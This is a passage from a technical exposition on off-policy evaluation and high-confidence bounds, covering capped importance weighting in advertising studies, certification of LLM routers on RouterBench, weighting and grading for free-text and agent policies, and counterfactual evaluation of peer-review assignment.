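The size of this problem depends on how much the two policies differ. Suppose a company has logged 2 million sequences of 20 visits, choosing ad A or B by a fair coin toss at each visit, and wants to evaluate policies that show A more often.

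| Share of visits on which the target policy shows A | Largest possible weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38 | about 910,000 |
| 75% | 3,325 | about 23,000 |
| 90% | about 127,000 | about 100 |
| 100% | 1,048,576 | about 2 |

With one visit per record, the policy in the last row would have an effective sample size of about a million. With 20 visits, only about two people in the log saw ad A every time. Researchers call this the curse of horizon. Coverage is complete in every row, so the only problem is too few records, but no realistic amount of extra logging would fix that for the last two policies.

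Thomas and colleagues illustrated the problem with "mountain car", a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They generated 100,000 sequences of 20 decisions with a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate a better one. Returns ran from 0 to 1. The largest possible weighted return was about $10^{9.4}$, which would require a ratio of just under 3 at every step. The largest in the data was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

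### Capping the weighted returns

Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound both depend on the largest possible value, so here they must allow for a sequence with a value in the billions, even though nobody has ever seen one. Thomas and colleagues got around this by reducing the large values. This cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the reduced mean is also a lower bound on the real one.

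Let $X_i$ be the weighted return of sequence $i$, and replace it with $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$ for some cap $c$. The capped values lie between 0 and $c$, so Maurer and Pontil's inequality applies to them with $c$ in place of the astronomical range. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7\,c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar Y$ and $S^2$ are the mean and sample variance of the capped values. The theorem requires independent sequences and returns that are never negative. It also lets the analyst pool sequences from several logging policies, and even give each its own cap, because it only needs every $X_i$ to have a mean no higher than the target policy's value. For the same reason, the bound survives missing coverage, like the lower bound at Bing.

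A high cap makes the last term large, while a low one reduces the mean too much. The best cap for the mountain-car data was around 100, at which the last term lowers the bound by less than 0.01. But an analyst who tries many caps on the same data and keeps the highest bound loses the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues therefore used a randomly chosen 5% of the sequences to predict which cap would give the highest bound on the rest, then computed the bound once on the other 95%.

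On the same 100,000 sequences, four inequalities gave these 95% lower bounds:

| Inequality | What its width depends on | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value, divided by $\sqrt n$ | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value, divided by $n$ | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest value in the data | 0.055 |
| Capped empirical Bernstein | The chosen cap | 0.154 |

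The first two bounds are useless because the value is already known to be at least 0. Anderson's inequality, published in 1969, uses the whole distribution of the recorded values, so it doesn't depend on the largest possible value. However, it applies only when all the sequences come from a single logging policy. The capped bound is within a fifth of the sample mean of 0.191.

Unlike the clipping at Bing, this method counts values above a cap $c$ as $c$ instead of zero, and it chooses the cap on separate data, which keeps the guarantee exact. In his dissertation, Thomas compared the two on a small grid-navigation problem, and the capped bound was tighter in every experiment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents a bound of this form and calls it "a safety certificate, not a symmetric standard error".

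### The advertising study

For the advertising test, Thomas and colleagues fitted a simulator to data from a Fortune 50 company's website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. All the sequences in the study came from this simulator, so the bound was not applied directly to the website data. The simulator described each visitor with 31 numbers and updated them after every visit. The policy chose between two broad classes of ads 20 times per visitor and received a reward of 1 for each click.

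Clicks were rare and nearly random. The old policy's value was about 0.0765 clicks per sequence, or 0.38% per visit, so most sequences contained no clicks. The new policy, produced by a reinforcement learning algorithm, had a value of 0.086. The team knew both values from running each policy a million times in the simulator, which a company with real customers could not do before deployment.

After 2 million sequences from the old policy, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's value was 0.077. This is above 0.0765, so the logged data showed an improvement with 95% confidence before the new policy had chosen any ads. After 5 million sequences, the bound was 0.0803. The team then ran the new policy for a million sequences and added those to the data, which raised the bound to about 0.081 (the paper prints 0.81, evidently a misprint). The bound from Hoeffding's inequality never rose above −22.

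Because the data were simulated, the study is good evidence that the bound works when its assumptions hold, and it indicates roughly how many sequences the bound needs. It doesn't show that a real company skipped a trial and turned out to be right. In a simulator, the propensities are exact, no unrecorded cause interferes and visitors' habits never change. On a real website, 2 million sequences of 20 visits would mean 40 million visits, or several months of traffic at a few hundred thousand a day. The same team's companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), notes that companies commonly retrain their ad policies every day because conditions shift. That makes it harder to assume that conditions would stay the same over the months needed to gather the log.

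### A proven improvement that may be too small

Thomas and colleagues did not recommend deployment based on the first bound. An increase from 0.0765 to 0.077 is 500 extra clicks per million visitors, which may not cover the cost of installing a new policy. The second bound guarantees 3,800 extra clicks, and the true gain was 9,500.

Comparing the bound with the old policy's value is a mistake when the decision depends on something else. If installing the new policy costs as much as 2,000 clicks per million visitors are worth, the limit to fix in advance is 0.0785. The result after 2 million sequences is then inconclusive, and the result after 5 million is a certificate. The team also plotted the confidence attached to every possible lower bound, so that a manager could look up the figure that mattered. As Thomas points out, these confidences do not all hold at once, so picking a convenient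 point on the curve after seeing it weakens the guarantee.

A live test of the new policy could have given the same bound of 0.077 with fewer than 40,000 sequences, by a rough calculation that uses the same inequality and treats clicks as independent. Even if the new policy had earned no clicks at all, a test of that size would have lost the company about 3,000 clicks. So for this problem a small live test looks better than waiting for 2 million logged sequences, unless the company already has them. A live test would be harder to justify if each bad sequence could injure someone.

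A second study, in Thomas's dissertation, needed far fewer records. He fitted a simulator to data from another large company, cut the horizon to 10 because few visitors came back more often than that, and improved the estimator. He also drew a tenth of the sequences from a policy that chose ads at random. With 100,000 sequences in total, the lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447%. The old policy's rate was 0.432%, and the new policy's true rate was about 0.496%. Because several things changed between the two studies, the shorter horizon is not the only reason the second needed fewer records. By the time Thomas finished the dissertation, researchers at Adobe were using his confidence plots to evaluate new policies.

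The method is much weaker at showing that a policy is bad. For an upper bound on value, Thomas suggests turning returns into losses before weighting them. In the advertising problem nearly every sequence has close to the maximum loss, so the weighted losses vary almost as much as the weights do, and capping them removes a noticeable part of the total. If the cap removed just 5% of the weight, the upper bound on the click rate could not fall below about 5%, more than ten times the rates in question. For rare harms the difficulty is reversed, as with missing coverage at Bing, and it is harder to show that a policy is safe.

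### Tighter bounds from approximation

The capped bound is very cautious. In the companion paper, Thomas and colleagues tested it on a skewed distribution meant to resemble weighted returns. A 95% bound may fail in up to 5% of trials, but this one failed in none of 100,000, which suggests that it was wider than necessary.

The *bootstrap* is one way to use up the permitted error. The analyst randomly draws as many sequences as the log contains, with replacement, and recomputes the estimate. Repeating this some 2,000 times shows how much the estimate varies, and a low percentile of the results, usually corrected for skew, serves as the lower bound. In the same test, this bound's error rate stayed close to the intended 5%. In mountain car, approving a better policy took 900 sequences with the capped bound but could take as few as 50 with bootstrap bounds.

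In return, the analyst gives up the finite-sample guarantee. The bootstrap assumes that the log is representative of what could have happened, and with product weights it often isn't. If the log contains none of the rare sequences with enormous weights, no resample will contain them either, and the bound will be too low. That is safe for a lower bound on clicks but not for an upper bound on injuries. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such bounds "semi-safe". They also tried Student's t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed, and found it less efficient than the bootstrap on heavy-tailed data.

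The companion paper also addresses the problem of testing many policies on one log. Its algorithm uses a fifth of the sequences to search for a promising candidate, then tests only that candidate on the other four fifths. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found". Because the algorithm runs only one test, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, however many policies the search considered.

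### Models and self-normalised weights

Another approach is to learn a model of how the world responds to actions. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) fitted such a model to each resample of the log and ran the target policy inside it. This needs no product of weights and works even if the logging policy is unknown. However, if no model in the chosen family matches the real world, more data bring the bound closer to the wrong number. In one of their tests, a badly chosen family gave a bound that stayed too low, and they warn that in another problem it could just as easily be too high. Their formula for the worst-case bias was too loose to subtract from the bound. Where safety must be strictly guaranteed and the data are available, they recommend exact bounds of the capped kind.

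A doubly robust estimate uses a model without having to trust it. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to sequences. They start from an estimate $\hat q$ of the *Q-function*, the expected total future reward of taking a given action in a given state and following the target policy afterwards. Let $\hat v(s)$ be the average of $\hat q$ over the target policy's actions in state $s$, and $w_t$ the weight of decision $t$ alone. Working backwards from $D_{T+1}=0$, they compute

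$$D_t=\hat v(s_t)+w_t\big(r_t+D_{t+1}-\hat q(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

and $D_1$ is the estimate from that sequence. The weights now multiply only the model's errors. If the propensities are right and $\hat q$ comes from separate data, the estimate is unbiased however poor the model is.

But even a perfect $\hat q$ removes only the noise due to the logging policy's choice of actions. The randomness in rewards and in how the world responds remains, and the weights still multiply it. Adobe's simulated visitors clicked almost at random, so a good model would probably have helped little. It helped a great deal in mountain car, where the world responds predictably. When Jiang and Li used the doubly robust estimates to choose new policies, they accepted larger changes and gained much more than with plain weighting. They repeated the test with candidate policies deliberately trained to do badly, and with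 5,000 sequences the doubly robust method was about as safe as plain weighting. Their bounds used a normal approximation because they found strict bounds too pessimistic in practice.

Self-normalised estimates, which divide by the sum of the weights, have a more dangerous weakness. With a single sequence, the weight cancels out and the estimate is the return under the old policy. As sequences accumulate, the estimate moves towards the new policy's value. If the old policy is better, the lower bound can start out above the new policy's true value, and in some of Thomas's grid tests the error rate with few sequences was far above 5%. He considers this tolerable when the question is whether the new policy beats the old one, because the bound still rarely exceeds the old policy's value. This reasoning doesn't apply to an absolute limit, such as a maximum injury rate, because a harmful new policy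 could appear to meet the limit because the old policy was safe.

*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound for single decisions that accounts for the bias. The method simulates new actions from the logging policy to see how much the sum of the weights could vary, and shrinks the estimate accordingly. This requires knowing the logging policy exactly, and the proof assumes that each situation has one correct action, which earns 1, while all others earn 0. The proof does not extend to sequences of decisions.

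### Looking at the data more than once

The advertising study computed a bound, found it too low to justify deployment, and collected more data. Each bound had its own 5% risk, so the risk that at least one of the first two was wrong could be as high as 10%. If two checks are planned in advance, allowing 2.5% for each keeps the combined risk to at most 5% and widens the main margin by about 9%. A company that checks every day without a fixed end needs a bound valid at any stopping time, such as the one from Wang's betting method. At any given sample size, such a bound is usually somewhat wider than one designed for that size alone.

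### Replacing the product of weights

The curse of horizon comes from treating each sequence as a unique history, but the history often doesn't matter. If two visitors are in the same state, and their future behaviour depends only on that state, it makes no difference which ads they saw earlier. The analyst then only needs to estimate how much more often the target policy would be in this state and take this action than the logging policy was.

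The gain is easiest to see in the variance of the best possible estimate. Let $\sigma_t^2$ be the variance of what follows decision $t$, meaning the reward plus the value of the next state. Leaving aside a term for the starting state, the variance per sequence is

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(w_1\cdots w_t)^2\,\sigma_t^2\big]\quad\text{or}\quad\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\left(\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)}{d_t^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)}\right)^{\!2}\sigma_t^2\right],$$

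where $d_t^\pi$ and $d_t^\mu$ are the probabilities that each policy reaches that state and takes that action at step $t$. The first expression is a limit that Jiang and Li proved for the case where every history counts as a different state. The second applies when histories can share states. In the coin-tossing example, if earlier ads have no effect on a visitor's later state, the ratio for ad A at the twentieth visit is 2 instead of $2^{20}$. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the second limit grows polynomially with the horizon, not exponentially.

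*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) turns these ratios into confidence intervals. The method learns the ratios from the log without knowing the logging policy, then reports the lowest and highest values produced by any slight, statistically plausible reweighting of the records. The main analysis assumes that the recorded steps are independent, which successive steps in a sequence are not, though according to the paper the analysis extends to some dependent data. The method also needs a family of functions rich enough to represent the Q-function. If the closest function in the family is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the result can be off by up to $2\varepsilon$, and the interval does not account for this error.

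Other intervals start from the Q-function, which at each step should equal the reward plus its own value at the next step, apart from random noise that averages zero. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, bounded how large these discrepancies can be by chance. Their method rules out any function with larger discrepancies, and the interval covers the values that the remaining functions imply. It holds for finite samples and dependent steps, even if the logging policy is unknown and changes over time. Every step counts as data, so 1,000 sequences of 20 visits provide 20,000 observations instead of 1,000. If the log repeats one step over and over, the interval stays wide.

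All these methods require the recorded state to contain everything relevant to the future. Adobe's simulator met this condition because the same 31 numbers determined what its visitors did next, but real visitors remember things that no company records. Learning a value function has other difficulties too, and in some constructed decision problems value estimates fail even with good data.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

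Recent work has mostly tried to learn more from small logs. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to build intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for predicting the outcomes of single decisions and leaves sequences of decisions to future work.

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents a bootstrap for sequences that simulates new logs instead of resampling the recorded sequences. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, builds a simulator from the counts, and runs the logging policy in the simulator. Each simulated log gives a new estimate, and the spread of these estimates gives the interval. The method can also use incomplete sequences, because it needs only individual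 steps. It requires a small number of distinct states and complete coverage, and the paper proves its validity only in the limit of large samples.

The method did well with plenty of data. On a ten-step problem with 100 sequences, its 95% intervals had an average width of 1.36 and contained the true value in 93% of trials, compared with 1.53 and 92% for resampling whole sequences. In a harder test, an agent moved along the edge of a cliff, with a penalty of 50 for falling off. With 500 sequences, the intervals were about 3.5 wide and contained the true value 95% of the time. With 50, they contained it only 72% of the time, even though their average width was 687. Resampling whole sequences was more reliable there, at 93%, but its intervals averaged 944 wide. With so few sequences, almost any question about the policy would remain unresolved.

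## Choosing language models from logs: success with a few options, failure with free text

Many companies have several language models and use a program called a router to choose which one answers each request. The router might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. The request is the situation, the choice of model is the action and the router is the policy. Unlike Adobe's policies, a router makes one decision per record and has only a few actions, so its weights stay small. In their October 2026 study, Bourigault and Bourigault asked when data logged under one router is enough to prove that another would keep costs within a limit.

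### Limiting how often a request costs too much

An operator might require that at least 95% of requests cost no more than a fixed budget, which is different from limiting the average cost. Suppose 90 requests in 100 cost 1 cent each and the other ten cost 21 cents each. The average is 3 cents, which satisfies an average limit of 4 cents, but 10% of the requests exceed a budget of 4 cents. A router that spent 50 dollars on one request in a hundred would exceed the average limit but could still satisfy the 95% rule, because that rule limits how often requests exceed the budget, not by how much.

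Importance weighting can still handle this requirement. Each request counts as 1 if it went over budget and 0 otherwise. The router passes if an upper confidence bound on its over-budget rate is at most 5%.

Bourigault and Bourigault worked out how many records such a certificate needs in a constructed family of problems. Let $u$ be the share of requests that may go over budget, $W$ the largest weight, $K$ the number of candidate routers and $\delta$ the accepted risk of approving a bad one. The safety margin $\gamma$ is the distance between $u$ and the router's true rate. The number of records then grows as

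$$n\;\propto\;\frac{W\,u\,\ln(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2}.$$

The factor $W$ appears because if the logging policy picks a model once in $W$ requests, only one record in $W$ is useful for evaluating that model. The margin has a much stronger effect. With a limit of 5%, a router whose true rate is 4% needs about six times as many records as one whose true rate is 2.5%. Adding candidates has a smaller effect. At $\delta$ = 5%, going from 32 to 1,024 candidates raises the number of records needed by about half.

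For this family of problems, no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor. In simulations, the empirical Bernstein bound needed about five times the formula's value to have a 90% chance of approving the one acceptable candidate, and a betting method needed three to four times.

### Two certificates from the same log

RouterBench is a public table of results for 36,481 prompts and five models, from GPT-4 down to the small Mistral-7B. It lists the quality and dollar cost of every model's answer to every prompt, so researchers can calculate any router's actual performance. Bourigault and Bourigault used 10,944 of the prompts to build 32 routers and set a budget. They drew simulated logs from the rest, choosing a model at random for each request and including only that model's cost in the data for the certificate.

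The most accurate router had a quality of 0.779 but went over budget on more than 90% of requests. The best router that met the 95% requirement had a quality of 0.614. If no router passed, the operator would fall back on Mistral-7B for every request, with a quality of 0.305.

The first certificate put an upper bound on the share of requests over budget. With 3,640 records, it approved a router in all 300 repetitions, and the mean quality was 0.607. The second put a lower bound on the share within budget. With the same logs, it approved a router only 0.3% of the time and otherwise left the operator with the fallback, so the mean quality was 0.305. To reach a 90% chance of approval, the over-budget certificate needed about 1,900 records and the within-budget certificate about 26,700. When the requirement rose from 95% to 99% of requests, the over-budget certificate needed 8,600 records, while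 300,000 were not enough for the within-budget certificate.

The within-budget certificate adds up the weights of the requests that stayed within budget, so a request that went over counts as zero whichever model answered it. Suppose the logging policy picks model A or B with equal probability, and two logs hold four requests each. In the first log, A answered three requests and went over budget on two of them, while B answered one and stayed within budget. In the second log, A and B are swapped. Both logs contain one successful request for each model and two failures, so the within-budget calculation gives the same result for both, although the first log suggests that A is more likely to go over budget and the second suggests that B is.

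The courier shop had the same problem when it counted intact parcels instead of broken ones. Bourigault and Bourigault proved that, in the family of problems they studied, no method of analysing the within-budget figures can make up for the missing labels. The remedy, as described earlier, is to store the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares. On RouterBench, over-budget bounds rebuilt from these totals matched those calculated directly to about 14 decimal places and led to the same decisions.

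### How much to randomise

Choosing a model at random for every request is a large experiment in itself. An operator could instead send most requests to the default model and choose at random only for the rest. The next table gives the number of records the over-budget certificate needed for a 90% chance of approval. The last column, calculated from the published settings, shows how many of those records came from each model other than the default.

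| Share of requests with a random choice | Largest weight | Records needed | Records of each other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 1,900 | about 380 |
| 50% | 10 | 3,600 | about 360 |
| 20% | 25 | 8,600 | about 340 |

The last column hardly changes. Randomising less makes each day of logging less risky, but the operator has to log for longer and ends up trying the unusual models about as many times.

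Running the new router is not always the most informative way to log either. One test targeted a router that used Mistral-7B for most requests and GPT-4 for a few, with a true rate of 4.5%, just under the 5% limit. When 90% of the logging followed this router and 10% was random, a betting certificate needed 27,000 records. It needed only 4,500 when the logging used GPT-4 more often, because the log then held more of the requests likely to go over budget. The drawback is a higher share of expensive requests during logging, the same kind of drawback as in Gupta and Maji's design for live tests.

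Bourigault and Bourigault also checked a certificate against new results. Seven configurations of open-weight models answered mathematics problems, and at most 10% of answers could be longer than 2,161 tokens (words or pieces of words). A log of 9,800 problems, each answered by one randomly drawn configuration, gave an upper bound of 9.7% on the selected router's share of overlong answers. On 2,000 held-back problems, 102 answers (5.1%) were too long. A simpler way of combining the two sources of problems would have been inconclusive, because its bound from the same log was 11.1%, above the 10% limit.

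The check covered only one router, and the new problems came from the same two collections as the old ones, so it doesn't show what would happen if users started asking different kinds of questions. The certificates cover only cost or length, so the quality estimates used to choose among the approved routers have no guarantee.

### Choosing the best candidate and certifying it

As in the courier shop example, an operator who uses one log to pick the best of many candidates needs a wider bound, because the risk of a false approval can grow quickly with the number of candidates. Suppose 32 routers are all slightly over the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing by mistake. If their errors were independent, at least one would pass 81% of the time.

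Actual error rates depend on how cautious the bound is and how similar the candidates are. In one simulation with 32 unacceptable candidates, a rule without corrections for the number of candidates or for tuning the bound approved one of them in about 10% of logs, twice the nominal 5%. On RouterBench, when the routers were just over the limit, a betting certificate that lacked only the correction for the number of candidates approved a bad router in 26% of logs with 32 routers, 67% with 128 and 100% with 1,024. With the correction, the highest rate in these tests was 0.8%.

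The correction, which produces the $\ln K$ term in the formula, can be larger than necessary when candidates are near-duplicates, because it counts each one as if it were new.

Another approach, used in Thomas and colleagues' companion paper, is to choose a candidate on one part of the log and certify it on the rest. On RouterBench, splitting the log in half took 6.6 to 11 times as many records as using the whole log with a correction and the same kind of bound. The router chosen on the selection half was often just under the limit, so the margin was small and certifying it took many records.

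The correction works only if the list of candidates is fixed before anyone looks at the log. In the paper's counterexample, there are 10,000 possible actions, each with a 50% chance of success, and a log of 10,000 records whose actions were chosen uniformly at random. About 1,840 actions will appear exactly once and have succeeded. A policy that picks uniformly at random among these has an estimated success rate of 100% but a true rate of 50%. The usual warning signs are absent, since the average weight is exactly 1, the largest is about 5.4 and the effective sample size is about 1,840.

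### When the action is a whole response

A log of free text is closer to that example than to RouterBench, because responses rarely appear twice unless they are very short. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested whether weighting could still work in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models, and collected answers from five policies. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with standard instructions. The targets were a copy of it with a different random seed, the same model with changed instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give poor and confusing answers.

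GPT-5 scored every answer, and a policy's average score served as its true value. The test therefore measures agreement with GPT-5, whose scores may differ from users' opinions of the answers.

To calculate a weight, the researchers fed a recorded response into each model and multiplied the probabilities of its successive tokens. They then used the weighted log to rank the five policies and counted how many pairs were in the right order. With self-normalised weights, 38% of pairs were in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. For the three policies that really differed from the logging policy, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log.

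Landesberg and Narayan next smoothed the weights, using scores that a cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, gave the responses. This raised the effective sample size for those three policies to between 82% and 95%. They expected the smoothing to fix the ranking, but the share of correctly ordered pairs rose only to 47%.

Smoothing makes the weights more even without adding any examples of what the new policies would write. In the extreme case, every weight would be 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but the estimate for every policy would be the old policy's value. The results are consistent with this explanation: when the deliberately bad policy was excluded, the smoothed estimates had a typical error of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly worse than the 0.022 for a method that used new responses. Estimates that stay near the old policy's value will be roughly right when the policies are similar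 in quality, but they can't be used to tell which policy is better.

### Measuring coverage for text

A language model gives nearly every text some probability, however small, so coverage can be formally complete even when the log contains almost nothing the new policy would write. To detect this, Landesberg and Narayan computed each response's average negative log-probability per token under the new policy, which is higher for less likely responses. They found the level that 90% of the new policy's own responses fall below, then counted how many logged responses also fall below it.

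| Target policy | Effective sample size, original weights | Effective sample size, smoothed weights | Logged responses typical of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with a new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Changed instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

They recommend against relying on the log when the last figure is below 70%, and only the copy meets that threshold. The threshold was chosen for about 5,000 records and differences in value of about 0.02.

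They also derived a lower bound on the error of any estimate that uses the original weights:

$$\text{standard error}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta\,n}}\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the target's responses that fall in its typical region (0.9 by construction), and $\beta$ is the share of logged responses that fall there, as in the last column of the table. Within that region, $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses. Smoothed weights can give a smaller standard error than this, but may bias the estimate.

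Low coverage explains only part of the problem. Landesberg and Narayan calculate that the error for the larger model is inflated 24-fold, but low coverage accounts for a factor of only about 2.1 ($0.9/\sqrt{0.19}$). Most of the inflation must come from the mismatch term. The policy with changed instructions had better coverage than the larger model but a worse inflation factor, about 61. Coverage above 70% is therefore only weak evidence that a weighted estimate is reliable, though low coverage is a good reason to distrust one.

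The propensities were also unreliable. The copy was the same model with the same instructions, so all its weights should have been equal and its effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%. The researchers suspect differences in how the hosting service processed text and rounded its calculations, and they could not separate the effect of these errors from that of poor coverage. Many companies could not attempt the calculation because the main closed-model providers did not let customers score an existing chat response in this way.

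A simulation with exact probabilities shows that correct propensities would not have been enough for long texts. With medium or large changes of policy, the share of logged sequences typical of the target fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400, and the error of the weighted estimate grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. Weighting failed on long sequences of visits at Adobe for the same reason. It worked better for the smallest change of policy, so it may still be usable for short outputs or very slight adjustments to a model.

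### Fresh text as a contained trial

The method that worked collected new answers to the prompts from each candidate and graded them. GPT-4.1 nano graded all the answers, and GPT-5 graded a sample. A fitted curve then predicted GPT-5's grades from GPT-4.1 nano's grades and the length of the response. This method put 94% of pairs in the right order on average across many sample sizes, and 99% with about 5,000 prompts and GPT-5 grades for 5% of them.

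Most of the improvement came from having new text. Even the cheap model's raw grades ordered 91% of pairs correctly. Combining the calibrated grades with the weighted log in a doubly robust estimate brought no further improvement.

This method requires running the new policy, so logs alone are not enough. But no user sees the output, so a bad answer wastes only the money spent generating and grading it. For a chatbot, that is often an excellent compromise, but it can't show how users would react over a longer conversation, and it depends on the grader noticing anything that would do harm.

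Grading can go wrong when a policy produces answers unlike those used to fit the curve. For the deliberately unhelpful policy, the predictions were too high by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. Landesberg and Narayan found this error by comparing the predictions with GPT-5 grades for that policy's own answers. They recommend checking about 50 to 200 answers per policy this way. The predictions still correctly ranked this policy last, but a company that required a minimum quality score could have been badly misled.

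Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw grades never contained the true value because they didn't account for the grader's bias. Intervals that corrected for the bias and allowed for error in the fitted curve contained the true value about 95% of the time.

### A simulated environment for agents

A trial of this kind is harder to contain when the model is an agent, which takes a series of actions such as searching a website, opening pages and placing an order. Each action changes what the agent sees next, and some cannot be undone. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the agent in an environment learned from logs.

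Their system first compresses each observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. An adapter turns these numbers into a form the agent can read in place of the page's words. After the agent chooses an action, a diffusion model produces the numbers for the next page by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Other parts of the system predict the reward and whether the task is over. The agent and the simulated environment take turns until the run ends, and the estimate is the average total reward over repeated runs. This method works even if the logging policy is unknown, and it doesn't require multiplying weights.

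The system also steers the simulation towards pages where the agent's later actions would be likely. This is questionable, because a real website responds to a click in the same way no matter who made it, and the agent already influences the simulation by choosing its own actions. Liu and colleagues derive the steering from importance weighting but don't divide by the logging policy's probabilities. Without that division, a perfect learned model gives an exact result only if the logging policy was equally likely to make every sequence of choices, although they state that a perfect model is enough. Steering still seemed to help in a single run on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where removing it cut the rank correlation with real results from 0.90 to 0.30.

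The main experiments used four standard test environments and six combinations of logging and target policies. The rank correlation between estimated and real performance ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82. The best of the older methods, self-normalised weighting, averaged 0.48, and plain weighting averaged −0.61.

These results are encouraging, but the test was rather easy. Five of the six comparisons each ranked only five policies, which were versions of one agent with a random action substituted 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Assuming that more random behaviour is worse would probably have done well too. With only five points, the correlations are also very uncertain, and in one case the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The sixth comparison pooled two agents to give ten policies and had a correlation of 0.81, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.00.

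Liu and colleagues provide no bound on the simulator's total error, which can build up from one simulated step to the next. They tested whether its estimates rank policies correctly rather than whether the values are accurate. An operator therefore could not use the simulator to certify that an agent makes a harmful purchase in fewer than 1% of tasks. If the logs contain no such purchases, the simulator has no examples of their consequences to learn from. Liu and colleagues suggest a more modest use, which is to rank the candidates with the simulator and then test the best ones, or those that are hardest to tell apart, in a small number of real runs.

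## Assigning reviewers to papers: judging choices that were never made

Landesberg and Narayan got around poor coverage by having each language model write new answers, which took little effort and reached no user. Conference organisers can't collect new reviews as easily, because each one takes up a volunteer's time. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) used existing records from two computer science venues to ask whether other ways of matching reviewers with papers would have led to better reviews. Many of the matches they needed to evaluate had no chance of occurring under the original assignment, so their propensity was zero and no importance weight exists for them. The researchers could still calculate a range for the value by making some assumptions about the missing outcomes.

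### Randomised assignment at two venues

Large conferences use software to assign reviewers. It scores each possible match by how closely the paper resembles the reviewer's own publications, how well their subject areas agree, and how much the reviewer says they want to review the paper (their "bid"). It then looks for the assignment with the highest total score. Organisers usually choose the scoring formula by hand after checking a few matches. A live experiment could compare two formulas, but past experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, needed many extra reviews.

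The randomness in the records came from an anti-fraud measure. Investigators had found groups of reviewers who arranged to review and approve one another's papers. Some conferences responded by capping the probability of any single match, so that nobody could count on getting a friend's paper. The software maximises the expected total score subject to the cap, then draws an assignment at random, so every match has a known probability.

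The venues were a 2021 workshop on differential privacy (a technique for protecting personal data) and AAAI 2022 (a large artificial intelligence conference). For AAAI, the study covers only the choice of one senior reviewer per paper.

| | Workshop | AAAI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 95 | 8,450 |
| Reviewers | 35 | 3,145 |
| Reviews per paper | 3 | 1 |
| Cap on the probability of a match | 0.50 | 0.52 |
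| Scale for expertise | 1 to 4 | 0 to 5 |

The outcome was each reviewer's self-rated expertise on the paper. Ratings of confidence gave similar results. Neither is quite the same as review quality, since an expert can write a careless review.

A cap of 0.52 on the probability of any assignment guarantees only that at least two of the 3,145 reviewers had a chance of getting each AAAI paper. If a target policy prefers a reviewer who had no chance, the log doesn't cover that choice.

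### Bounding the missing outcomes

As at Bing, the value of a target policy is the sum of a covered part, which importance weighting can estimate, and an uncovered part. For the uncovered part, the analyst knows how often the target policy would make each choice but not how those choices would turn out. *Partial identification* means finding the range of values compatible with the data and assumptions when they don't determine a single value.

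Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 1, and the records cover 80% of the target policy's choices, with an average outcome of 0.6. These choices contribute 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the policy's value. The other 20% could add anything from 0 to 0.2, so the value lies between 0.48 and 0.68. This is a Manski bound. Like the coverage term at Bing, it assumes only that outcomes stay within the scale.

Monotonicity is a stronger assumption. Here it means that if one match scores at least as high as another on text similarity, subject agreement and bid, its outcome is at least as good. If every unseen match scores at least as high on all three as some recorded match with an outcome of 0.6, the range shrinks to 0.60–0.68. Comparing unseen matches with recorded ones that score higher can lower the upper end in the same way.

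Smoothness means that similar matches have similar outcomes. The analyst chooses a measure of distance $d$ and a limit $L$ on how fast the expected outcome $m(x)$ of a choice $x$ can change:

$$|m(x)-m(x')|\le L\,d(x,x').$$

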